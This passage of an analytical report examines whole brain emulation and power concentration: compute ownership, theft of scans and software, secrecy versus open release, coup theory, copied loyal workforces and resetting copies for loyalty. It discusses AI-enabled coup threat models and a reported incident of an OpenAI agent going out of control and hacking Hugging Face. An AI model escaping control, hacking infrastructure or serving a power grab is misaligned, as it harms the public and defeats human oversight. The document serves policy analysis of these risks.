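In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson considered a far wider range of speeds. He took a thousand times human speed as typical for emulated workers and thought a million times feasible. However, he was describing a mature industry with purpose-built hardware, while the memo describes racks of existing AI chips.

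An owner could add chips so that each had fewer neurons to update, but network delays would soon limit the speed. At a hundred times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, and a message on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop. Signals between distant brain regions need not arrive by the next step, because they take several milliseconds to travel in a real brain. Feng and colleagues used these delays to send many spikes ahead of time. At a million times human speed, however, several milliseconds shrink to several nanoseconds, and light travels only a metre or two in that time. Ana's petabytes would have to fit inside a machine about the size of a wardrobe, which physics may allow but no one knows how to build.

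In a political crisis, a team running at three times human speed could do three days' thinking in one, which a well-staffed ministry could match with night shifts. At a thousand times human speed, the team could do almost three years' thinking in a day, and could plan a seizure of power in detail before a court or parliament had time to meet.

### Who owns the computing power

A 10% share is realistic for one company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is an average of 14% each. Capacity is similarly concentrated by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

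The companies that develop the leading AI models hold much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. At 20,000 chips per copy, OpenAI could have run 87 copies and SpaceXAI 31, if they had run nothing else.

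OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computers from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An emulation project in the same position would control the software and the scans, but the firm that owned the computers could switch them off. That power could protect the public if the firm objected to what the project was doing. It could also let the firm's executives, or a government with authority over them, take control of the project.

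An owner also can't easily give all its chips to copies of Ana, because most of the chips already serve paying customers or the company's own products. At $2 an hour each, 4 million chips bring in $70 billion a year, and the owner would lose that income in exchange for running 200 minds. No ordinary business would do this, but a ruler who expected to keep control of a country as a result might.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect unit for estimating the number of copies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the measure compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about 11,000 H200s could hold a copy that needs 20,000 H100s. An owner with newer chips might run nearly twice as many copies as the formula gives.

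Supply is more concentrated than ownership. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows that Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing capacity sold by the five main chip designers in the last quarter of 2025. Google came second with about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei shared the rest. All except Huawei rely mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on a single Dutch supplier for its most advanced lithography machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory produced outside China. Since memory limits the number of copies, these three companies could restrict emulation more directly than anyone who controlled only arithmetic capacity.

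However, suppliers control growth but not the machines customers already have. If they cut off an owner with 10% of the world's chips, its copies would keep running and the owner would fall behind gradually. If the world's total grew 2.5-fold in a year, the owner's share would drop to 4%. Governments can also build capacity outside this supply chain. LineShine uses its own Arm-based processors, and its nodes have 13 petabytes of memory in total. That is enough to hold three or four copies, although most of it is ordinary memory that would run them slowly.

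### The neuron model as property

Scans and computers cannot produce an emulation without a software model of how neurons behave. A developer can reuse that model for later templates because people seem to differ mostly in their wiring, which the scan records, and much less in the rules their neurons follow.

Finding out how synapses change over hours and days is the expensive part. A laboratory could grow a human neuron from stem cells, stimulate it in a known way, wait, preserve it and measure its molecules. This destroys the neuron, so each experiment gives one reading. The memo's rough estimate is $100 million for a million readings and $5–10 billion for a hundred million, and nobody knows how many are needed to work out the rules by which synapses change. The neurons take one to three months to mature whatever the budget. A developer could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse,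 which would cost $20,000 to $2 million per reading with current methods.

If molecular simulation is good enough, the developer could cheaply adapt the model to a new person by rerunning the simulation with that person's versions of the proteins. If the developer has to rely on experiments instead, each new template might need some new tests on neurons with similar genes. The cost is therefore mostly, but perhaps not entirely, a one-time expense. Fitting the finished model to a particular scan will also take computing power, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much.

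Once the model works, supplying it to another user costs its owner almost nothing. The owner could sell licences, charge for each running copy, or keep the software on its own machines and make customers send in their scans. The last option would give the owner the most control. Even a hospital with a thousand preserved brains or a government with a million chips would need the owner to run their copies, and the owner could watch or stop any of them.

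The owner could also keep the best version for itself. Small errors in the rules for learning might matter a great deal, since among drugs that act on the same molecular machinery, benzodiazepines make it harder to form new memories and common antidepressants alter emotional responses. An emulation built on slightly wrong rules might think fluently and still become a different person over a few weeks. A customer with an inferior licence might not notice until the copy had been in charge of something important. The owner could even license a version with long-term learning switched off, which, according to the memo, would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

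Secrecy would probably not protect the model for long. Repeating the research might cost between $100 million and $10 billion, and a rival that can pay several billion dollars for a human scan can probably afford that too. Rivals would also learn from the first success that the problem is solvable and, if details leaked, which features of a neuron they could ignore. The owner's test data might be harder to replace. To know whether a neuron model is right, a developer needs recordings from living animals whose brains it later scans, so that it can compare the emulation with the original. Such paired datasets are very rare, and a rival with a stolen or reinvented model but no paired data would struggle to tell whether its emulation of Ana was accurate.

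## Theft, leaks and open release

An operator's monopoly lasts only while it can keep other people away from its scans, software and computers. Foreign governments, criminals and unhappy staff would have reasons to seek access to them. A theft might break a monopoly that threatened the public, or it might give control of Ana to someone worse than the operator.

### What each theft would give the thief

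*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that a scan and the software are useless without each other, so most thefts would supply only part of what an emulation needs.

The emulation software would be the easiest part to steal, since it might fit on a memory card. A rival government would gain the most, because it could pay for its own scans and computers but might have failed for years to work out how synapses change. The theft would end the monopoly, but it would not give the rival a scan of any particular person.

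A scan is much larger. A saved state of Ana, ready to run, would take up about 3.5 petabytes. That would fill nearly 120 hard disks of 30 terabytes each, or take a month to send over a 10-gigabit connection. An operator who watched outgoing traffic should notice the transfer, but might miss a technician who swapped disks during maintenance. A thief without the software could wait for it, because a stolen scan can't be cancelled like a bank card. If the software leaked ten years later, the thief could then run the file as a person.

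Some thieves would need only one copy. Ana knows where the electricity grid is vulnerable. A foreign intelligence service that stole a copy of her could question her, reset her when she refused to answer and try another approach. At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, $1 million would pay for 25 hours of questioning.

A thief who has neither a brain scan nor the software to run it can do little with stolen computing time except resell it. An intruder who takes over the operator's own machines is far more dangerous, because the scan and software are already loaded there and the intruder doesn't have to transfer petabytes of data.

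Encryption protects a file better in storage than in use. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that engineers could build systems that keep data encrypted throughout, but that in practice cloud servers decrypt data to process it because that is more convenient. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, either restricts the kinds of calculation or is extremely slow, according to an engineer quoted in Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021). It handles steps such as a neuron's firing threshold badly.

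A customer could also distil some of Ana's skills without stealing any files, by renting her and recording her answers to thousands of questions. AI companies already face this problem. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale. A month later, Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, described a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move records of a model's reasoning into another model, which could make such copying cheaper. An imitation of Ana might be able to run a power grid even if it had none of her childhood memories. An operator that wanted to keep her skills to itself might have to stop renting her out.

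### Hanson's warning about pirates

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes the worst outcome of a theft. Pirates who stole a single copy of a person might make millions of illicit copies and torture them into working as slaves in hidden places. The torture would leave no physical evidence, and the pirates could use cryptography to hide what they were running.

There isn't enough hardware for this yet. At 20,000 chips per copy, a million copies would need 20 billion H100s, about 500 times the world's present stock. Hanson assumed a smaller brain model with 10^15 bits of fast memory, which would fit on about 1,600 H100s, but a million copies of it would still need about 40 times the present stock. The warning becomes realistic if computing gets much cheaper or if imitations that run on one chip are good enough to do the work.

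Hanson expected emulated people to be somewhat paranoid about security. They might prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct on command or if anyone broke in. Without strong cryptography, they might also refuse to travel as data over a network.

These precautions assume that emulated people own the hardware they run on, but the operator would own Ana's chips and control any self-destruct mechanism built into them. The operator could use that mechanism to keep her from a rival, but she couldn't use it to escape from the operator. Destroying the running copy would also leave any backups intact. Hanson valued backups as a route to near-immortality, but each one is another file to steal.

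Hanson's later work gives a reason to expect less slavery. He argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that free copies in a competitive market would accept wages only a little above the cost of their hardware, so a slave owner would save very little by not paying them. But that argument applies only to owners who want profit. A ruler who wants guards that can't resign, or a spy who wants secrets, would still have a motive to enslave copies. If a sole project restricted the supply of copies, wages might also stay high, which would make slavery profitable.

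### Conditions for a safer arrival

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, consider what theft would mean for relations between states. They conclude that the danger depends on computer security and on the order in which the technologies arrive:

- Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise geopolitics.
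- Emulation is safer if it arrives sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.
- It may be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understand them, since more people would then be emulated at the start. Eckersley and Sandberg hold this view less firmly and say it depends more on the scenario.
- Open technology makes emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may make it more dangerous.

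They see some reason to think that computers can be secured, and so they tentatively favour open science and open-source software.

Eckersley's 2015 conversation helps explain why stolen computing matters. A billionaire who is a poor manager will struggle to build an effective organization, however much they spend. An emulated person could turn a thousand times the resources into a thousand times the capacity by making copies that all had the same goal. If those copies could hack, each computer they took over would run more hackers. Eckersley also worried that rival groups of emulations might have an incentive to attack first, and a rival's ability to grow this way would strengthen it.

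### How secure is computing time in 2026?

Criminals already steal computing time, though not yet on the scale that a full emulation needs. In October 2026 they twice broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI systems for more than 10,000 customers. The second time, they got in through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and they ran an unauthorised program on those machines, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. They also accessed customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training.

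In such attacks, known as LLMjacking, thieves resell access to AI models through underground services, and the victim pays for the computing (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Losses can reach $100,000 in a day, according to research by Google and its security firm Mandiant (cited in 林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 2,000 H100s for 24 hours, which is a tenth of what one copy of Ana needs in the central case but enough for 2,000 one-chip imitations.

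Owners can therefore probably protect computing time against thefts large enough to run whole emulations, because someone would notice 20,000 missing chips, but they can't reliably prevent smaller thefts. Property rights depend on courts as well as computer security, because a government that can seize a data centre by decree can take it without hacking it.

AI is making break-ins easier. CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter warning of the growing threat of AI-enabled attacks on US infrastructure. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, predicts that the short term will be more dangerous but that defenders will have the advantage in the long term, because AI systems will also get better at writing secure software. Emulation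 is probably decades away, so the long-term prediction matters more for it, and that prediction supports Eckersley and Sandberg's optimism.

Hardware is a bigger problem. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said that engineers would have to rebuild it from scratch to make it truly secure. Chips leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions, and many computers contain smaller components whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s. Better software would not remove these weaknesses. Even perfect hardware would not stop an administrator with a valid password from copying Ana.

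### Slow computers and early scans

Eckersley and Sandberg seem right that slower computers would allow a more gradual transition. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a 10% share that supports about 200 copies today would support nearly 20,000 in five years. Hanson similarly argued in 1994 that delay would make copying cheaper, so the first few people emulated could take over more jobs before anyone else caught up.

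However, an early date doesn't guarantee slow computers. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 scenarios with different assumptions about computing, scanning and neuroscience. Computing was the last obstacle in 56% of them, and in those, $1 million bought at most one emulation when the technology arrived. When scanning or neuroscience came last, emulation tended to arrive earlier, and the same money could buy hundreds of emulations, or billions in extreme cases. Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely guesses, but whatever the exact percentages, the first operator can make many copies at once if chips are already plentiful when neuroscientists finish their work. That danger looks more likely now than when Eckersley and Sandberg wrote, because biology has become the main obstacle.

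Slow computers would also keep ownership concentrated. If running a copy takes 20,000 chips, almost no thief could do it, but neither could most of the universities, small countries and courts that might act as a check on a single project.

The case for scanning early is weaker. Scanning hundreds of people before anyone had working software could give the first emulations many different skills and political views, whereas if the software came first, copies of one newly scanned person might make up the whole emulated workforce. But at billions of dollars per brain, nobody is likely to collect many human scans before knowing how to run them. Such a collection would also be a tempting target for theft, because its custodians might have to guard it for decades, and the software needed to use it might arrive suddenly, when computing was already cheap.

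### Looking for the electricity

Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, is much less worried about abuse. In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, Wong (2024) argues that early development will be open-source and that leading experts will watch it closely. Wong also argues that anyone who later tried to use emulations to cause destruction would stand out because of their enormous power consumption and suspicious hardware purchases.

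This would work against a criminal gang as long as emulation required a lot of electricity. The gang would struggle to explain a warehouse using 22 megawatts to run one copy of Ana. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulations use far more energy than a living brain, and in some they need more than the world's current electricity production. But if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met and emulation arrives late, the first emulations can need very little power. A one-chip imitation would draw about 1.1 kilowatts, less than many electric kettles.

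Outsiders can learn almost nothing about an owner with lawful data centres from its electricity use. At the end of 2025, one copy of Ana would have added little more than 1% to the power that OpenAI's computers used, or nothing if she replaced other work. Neither the power company nor the chip supplier would see anything unusual. Wong makes an exception for abusers inside the world's few very large data centres, on the grounds that these are constantly monitored. But the people monitoring them generally work for the owner, who is most able to concentrate power.

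An inspector inside the building might be able to recognize an emulation, because it leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle while it waits for memory. Open-source development would help inspectors know what to look for, but it wouldn't give them access to the building. Hanson notes in *The Age of Em* that enforcing global limits on copying would take strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. People seeking power would also have reason to take control of any body that could inspect every large computer.

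### Secrecy or release

Keeping the emulation software secret makes a stolen scan much less useful, but it also gives one operator control over every emulation. Publishing the software would end that control and let outsiders check it for hidden ways to deceive or alter Ana, but it would also remove the main obstacle to using a stolen copy of her scan.

Defenders can benefit from open technology too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that an openly released Chinese model helped contain an OpenAI agent that had gone out of control and hacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. People threatened by a ruler's emulated hackers might likewise need their own emulations. But if everyone ran the same published software, one undiscovered flaw could expose every copy. Eckersley called it an open question whether this uniformity makes systems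 less secure overall.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection, which applies long before anyone has a working human emulation. Others could take by-products of the research and use them to build superhuman AI. A closed project might reduce that risk, but it would be much more likely to become the only project.

The danger of releasing the software depends heavily on how many chips it takes to run a copy. If running Ana still took 20,000 chips, release would help perhaps a few dozen governments and companies, and they could watch one another. If running her took only one chip, release would help anyone with a stolen scan and a decent computer. Early release therefore looks safer than late release if the scans stay secret, perhaps under keys that several institutions hold jointly. But nobody can withdraw software once it is public, so a project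 that released it while copies were expensive to run would also be giving it to everyone who could afford to run one twenty years later.

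## Copied experts as a substitute for a willing workforce

Rulers depend on other people's work. Soldiers can stay in their barracks, officials can deliberately mislay paperwork, engineers can walk out of a power station and taxpayers can hide their income. If enough of them do so at once, the government can fall without a military defeat. Emulation would weaken this check if a ruler could fill the empty posts with capable copies at an affordable price.

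### What supporters get in return

Selectorate theory is an account of how leaders stay in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group within it whose support keeps the leader in power. The winning coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy, but only a few hundred generals, party bosses and police chiefs in a dictatorship.

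Leaders pay for support with public goods, such as security and schools, which benefit everyone, and private goods, such as permission to take bribes, which only the coalition receives. In 2026 Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, wrote the leader's budget as:

(price of public goods × amount) + (coalition size × private reward per member) ≤ revenue

A leader with $1 billion to spend can give 1,000 supporters $1 million each. If the leader needs ten million supporters, the same money comes to only $100 each, and building hospitals would be a better way to win their support.

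The coalition also protects the leader from everyone else. In the model, the public decides whether to rebel, and coalition members then choose whether to suppress the revolt, replace the leader or let the revolution succeed. They are more willing to suppress it if they expect to keep their places. New leaders can't reassure them much, because they are still learning whom they trust. For example, two of Fidel Castro's 21 original ministers were out of office by the end of 1959, and four more lost their posts in 1960. As a leader replaces distrusted members over the years, the rest feel safer, and the leader can spend less on everybody. Emulation could shorten this process, because a leader who had found one reliable police chief could copy that person.

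Melnick and colleagues found that governments do provide fewer public goods the longer a leader stays, but the effect is small compared with the differences between political systems. Leaders' health offers another test, because a dictator who may soon die can't promise supporters much. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) found that chronic illness affects a leader's risk of losing office, especially in autocracies.

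The theory's central claim is harder to test. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, objected that the theory's main results are biased because the statistical method behind them omits relevant variables. Coalition size also rises and falls with other features of democracy, so it is hard to tell which of them improves public services. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, later built a new measure and tested it against eight common indicators of regime type. It is fairly clear that leaders who answer to more people provide more for the public, but less clear that coalition size is the cause.

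### Why soldiers join coups

Armed supporters can remove a ruler, so the ruler has to worry about what they expect one another to do. Singh's *Seizing Power*, which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants, concludes that coups are coordination games, in which each officer tries to join the side that most other officers will join. Few of them want to fight their own army, and backing the loser can be fatal. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. They may also call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

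The Soviet coup of 1991 fits this account. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, reports that the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters then doubted that their own soldiers would obey and called off an attack on parliament.

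Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and argues that Singh gives too little weight to ideology and civilians. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion lost senior officers' support once the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered them to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases suggest that expectations decide coups, but that soldiers' convictions and public resistance help form those expectations.

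About half of all coup attempts succeed. Singh's data include 238 successes in 471 attempts, and *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) separately counts 229 in 477 from 1950 to 2017. Both figures may reflect plotters' decisions more than the governments they target. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) reasons that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, which keeps the success rate near one half even when coups become rare. In Capozza's model, weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power determine who wins, and extra people do not improve the odds. Albrecht and colleagues likewise found that coups led by officers within the political elite succeed much more often than those led by officers lower down.

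Two hundred copies in the right posts could therefore have disproportionate influence. They would also coordinate more easily, because copies from the same saved state could predict one another fairly well, while an ordinary officer has to guess what colleagues will do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, says in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a tenth of the armed forces could be enough for a coup if the rest stay passive. Copied commanders would still need obedient soldiers or armed machines to use force.

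### From loyal AI to emulated people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems and robots could replace all of these people and obey a single person. Military competition would encourage governments to adopt these machines, and a crisis might push them to do so before anyone had agreed on safeguards. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped stage it.

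The argument also applies to ordinary government. Many governments rarely use some of their legal powers because they lack staff, and cheap AI workers would let a president investigate every opponent's taxes. Officials could no longer obstruct the president by leaking, delaying or refusing. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies that exist to limit a president's power, such as electoral commissions.

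A faithful enough emulation of a lawyer could draft a decree as well as the original could, but it would also arrive with the original's views about whom to obey. AI developers, by contrast, can train a system to obey whomever they choose. Forethought describes people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, and a faithful copy would start out as reluctant as the original.

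There could also be far more AI workers than emulations. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030 if each needs about as much computation as the brain's useful work does, whereas an owner with a tenth of the world's chips could run only about 200 full emulations.

A ruler who used copies would also depend on other people. Guards would have to protect the data centre, technicians would have to replace failed chips, and a power company would have to supply about 4.4 gigawatts for 200 copies. In selectorate terms, the winning coalition would shrink but not disappear. The ruler could pay each remaining member more and would have less reason to spend on the public. But an administrator who could switch off all 200 copies would have more leverage than any official the copies replaced.

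### How a copied workforce would operate

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) explains how an operator could get more work out of a copy than out of the living person. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when tired or bored. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly, test how well it worked from each saved state, and keep the best state. For each short task, the operator would start a fresh copy from that state and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

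Suppose Ana normally works 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An operator who kept restarting her at her best could use all 168, or 4.2 times as many. If her best hours were also 1.5 times as productive as her average ones, she would produce 6.3 times as much in a week. But only the 1.5-fold productivity gain would raise her output per hour of computing, because an operator could run someone else on her chips while she slept.

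Restarting her should be quick. If each of her 20,000 chips can read 5 gigabytes a second from nearby storage, each can refill its 80 gigabytes of memory in 16 seconds. At $40,000 an hour, the wait costs about $180.

Briefing her could cost much more. Each fresh copy of Ana would remember nothing about the previous task and would need to learn what had changed since her state was saved. Shulman's solution is to save her again after she has been briefed. If an assignment takes three hours to explain and involves fifty separate tasks, briefing fifty copies would cost $6 million. Briefing one copy, saving her and starting all fifty from the new saved state would cost $120,000, plus about $35,000 for disks to store it.

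The operator could also use copies to find out how best to train her. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, building the next generation from the best and deleting the rest. This is unaffordable at present estimates, since even ten copies on a 500-hour course would cost $200 million, and a thousand would cost $20 billion. Shulman also considers changing the software to mimic the effects of drugs or brain surgery, but expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill.

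Shulman's method works best with people who accept deletion because they care about a shared goal or regard the other copies as themselves. He calls a group of such copies a superorganism. People who cared only about their own survival would prefer to escape, so the operator would have to guard against them.

A workforce of copies could also arise without a ruler planning it. Hanson describes an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, or to lend the copy enough to buy her own hardware, and she agrees as long as the copy can earn enough for a life worth living. She keeps agreeing until competition between the copies pushes wages down to that minimum. By then, many other contract lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her.

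Copies could borrow money to learn trades in which no emulated person has any experience. Hanson thinks a large group of nearly identical workers might have an advantage in contract law, since clients would know what to expect. If ordinary competition filled the courts and ministries with copies of a few people, a later ruler would have few other officials left to replace.

But this can't happen while a copy costs $40,000 an hour to run, because the lawyer's copy would have to charge at least that much to pay for her hardware. To compete with a living lawyer who charges $200 an hour, she would have to run on 100 chips instead of 20,000.

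### An interior ministry with ten templates

Imagine that a ruler distrusts the interior ministry, which runs the police and the borders. The ruler controls 4 million H100-equivalents and has scans of ten experienced people. The 200 copies might divide the work like this:

| Template | Copies | Work they take over | People the ministry still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior official | 10 | Setting priorities, dealing with other departments | Heads of those departments |
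| Lawyer | 40 | Drafting decrees, warrants and court papers | Judges and bailiffs |
| Intelligence analyst | 50 | Reading files and intercepted messages | Informants and telephone companies |
| Police planner | 20 | Planning patrols and raids | Police officers |
| Budget officer | 15 | Payroll and purchasing | Banks and suppliers |
| Software engineer | 20 | Maintaining databases | Technicians on site |
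| Personnel officer | 10 | Recruitment and discipline | Staff who accept the orders |
| Press officer | 10 | Writing statements and speeches | Broadcasters |
| Transport planner | 15 | Allocating vehicles and fuel | Drivers and mechanics |
| Border specialist | 10 | Deciding visa cases | Border guards |

If every copy worked around the clock at its best, the team would do the work of about 1,260 officials. It would cost $70 billion a year to run.

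Copied experts could write an arrest warrant in minutes, but a person or robot would still have to make the arrest. Forethought cites a rough estimate of $18 an hour for running a humanoid robot, which could fall below $1 with mass production, although robots can't yet match people at most physical jobs. Controlling each robot with a full brain emulation would be extremely expensive, so the ruler would need cheaper AI, and an AI that can police a street can probably do much of the copies' office work too.

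Copies would also lack local knowledge. Hanson notes that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. A copy of a retired police planner might know how to organise a raid but not which current station chiefs ignore orders. A plant that scanned one brain a year would need a decade to supply the ten templates, and the first one's knowledge would be ten years old by the time the last one arrived. Living officials could brief the copies, but they could also mislead them.

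The copies also couldn't force the public to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after widespread dissatisfaction, because the country couldn't function without the rest of society. Rulers similarly depend on taxpayers. Countries with large oil or mineral revenues tend to have less accountable governments, and Forethought warns that income from AI could have the same effect. Emulations at today's estimated cost would instead make a ruler more dependent on taxpayers. The copied ministry would cost $70 billion a year, and a ruler without AI or oil money would have to raise most of it from the public.

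Shulman describes a later stage in which billions of copies of one saved state staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", perhaps with one copy for every ordinary resident. At 20,000 chips per copy, a country of ten million people would need 200 billion chips, about 5,000 times the present world stock. If each copy needed only one chip, ten million would be enough, and some companies may own that many within a few years.

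Copies would be more useful in a weapons laboratory than in a police ministry, because more of the laboratory's work is design and calculation. They would also make secrecy easier. Forethought argues that nobody can build a significant military force in secret today because it takes many people a long time, and some of them would talk. Copies on a closed network couldn't tell anyone outside it. But human workers would still have to make the parts, handle explosives and run tests, and any of them might notice what the laboratory was building.

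### Shared blind spots

Copies of one analyst are poor at checking one another's work. Suppose an analyst has a one in ten chance of missing the sign that a document is forged. If five analysts make mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. Five copies of the same analyst might all miss it about one time in ten. Different briefings would make the copies differ a little, but they would still share their training, assumptions and prejudices.

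An opponent could exploit the copies' similarity. A forged message that fooled one copy would probably fool the other 49, and a former colleague of the template might know exactly what she tends to overlook. Hanson expects the lack of variety to be a disadvantage in creative trades. A security service also needs people who will question an accepted story, and a ruler who chose templates for their agreeable views would have fewer such people.

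The ministry could reduce the problem by having copies of the lawyer and copies of the analyst check each other's conclusions. More templates would help further, but each would require scanning another person, whom the ruler would have to trust.

### The price of a copied hour

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so a copy at $40,000 an hour costs 200 times as much. If copies ran at five times human speed, each hour of thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much. Speeds of one to three times look more realistic for 20,000 chips, which would make a copy about 70 to 200 times as expensive as the professional. Restarting a copy from the state in which it works best narrows the gap somewhat, but closing it would take far larger savings.

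AI is cheaper still. If one running instance of a leading AI system needs 8 to 16 chips, the hardware for one copy of Ana could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances, at $16 to $32 an hour each. The gap is even wider for a single memo. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text, and would cost less than ten cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. If the AI used a hundred times as many tokens to think first, the memo would still cost less than $10, compared with $120,000 for an emulated official who spent three hours on it.

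A ruler might pay far more than the market rate for loyalty, but could also bribe officials instead of replacing them with copies. For the $70 billion that 200 copies cost each year, the ruler could pay each of the 1,260 officials they replaced more than $55 million. Most officials would probably stay loyal for much less. Copying full emulations only makes sense for posts where the ruler can't buy reliable support or fears that a rival could offer more.

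### Cheaper copies, banned AI and trusted people

Distilling Ana into a one-chip imitation could remove most of the cost. The imitation would cost $2 an hour, a hundredth of a professional's rate. It might not change as she would over months, but Shulman's method might not require that, because if the operator replaced each copy after an hour, the imitation would only have to behave like her for that long. It would still compete with other AI systems, which developers can also shrink.

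A ban on advanced AI would remove that competition, but it might also rule out the cheap copies. Distilling Ana means training a neural network to do skilled human work, which such a ban would probably forbid. If the law allowed only full emulations, the ruler would again have to pay $40,000 an hour for work that living people do for $200. A ban on ordinary AI that exempted distilled people would be far more dangerous, because their owner would have the only cheap substitute for human workers.

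Emulation has the greatest advantage when a job needs a particular person. Ten copies of a ruler's most trusted aide would cost $3.5 billion a year, which many governments could afford. Each copy could supervise a department while AI systems did the routine work. Rulers might want such supervisors because they can't be sure that an AI is loyal to them. Davidson warns that a president could seize power with AI that only seemed loyal, and then lose it to the AI.

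The aides could read only a tiny fraction of what the AI systems wrote, and specialists can examine and retrain an AI much more easily than an emulated brain. The ruler would prefer the aide because of twenty years spent seeing how that person behaved under pressure. But during those years the aide was a free person with a career and a family, and might feel differently about the ruler after waking up as a copy on the ruler's machines.

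## Selecting, testing, editing and resetting copies for loyalty

An operator who fears that a copied aide will turn against the ruler can try to prevent it in several ways, most of which don't require understanding how a brain produces loyalty. The operator can choose a devoted person to scan, test the copies, reset them often, control what they learn, and reward or threaten them. Editing the emulated brain might achieve more than all of these, but it is the method scientists understand least.

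### Choosing a devoted template

Choosing loyal people to scan needs no new science, because rulers have always had to judge whom to trust. Interviews and background checks cost almost nothing compared with a scan. But if a template turns out to be disloyal, replacing it means scanning someone else's brain, which costs billions of dollars.

Few people are both highly skilled and completely devoted to a ruler. Suppose a country has 20,000 grid engineers, of whom one in 100 could run the national control room and one in 500 is completely devoted to the ruler. If the two traits are unrelated, only one engineer in 50,000 has both, so the country probably has nobody suitable. Anyone who qualified would also have to agree to a scan that would kill them.

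Shulman would also look for people who accept deletion. In a 2009 survey he cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might find a reset no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. But the machine in the survey makes only one copy, and someone willing to use it might still object to being deleted while other copies carried on.

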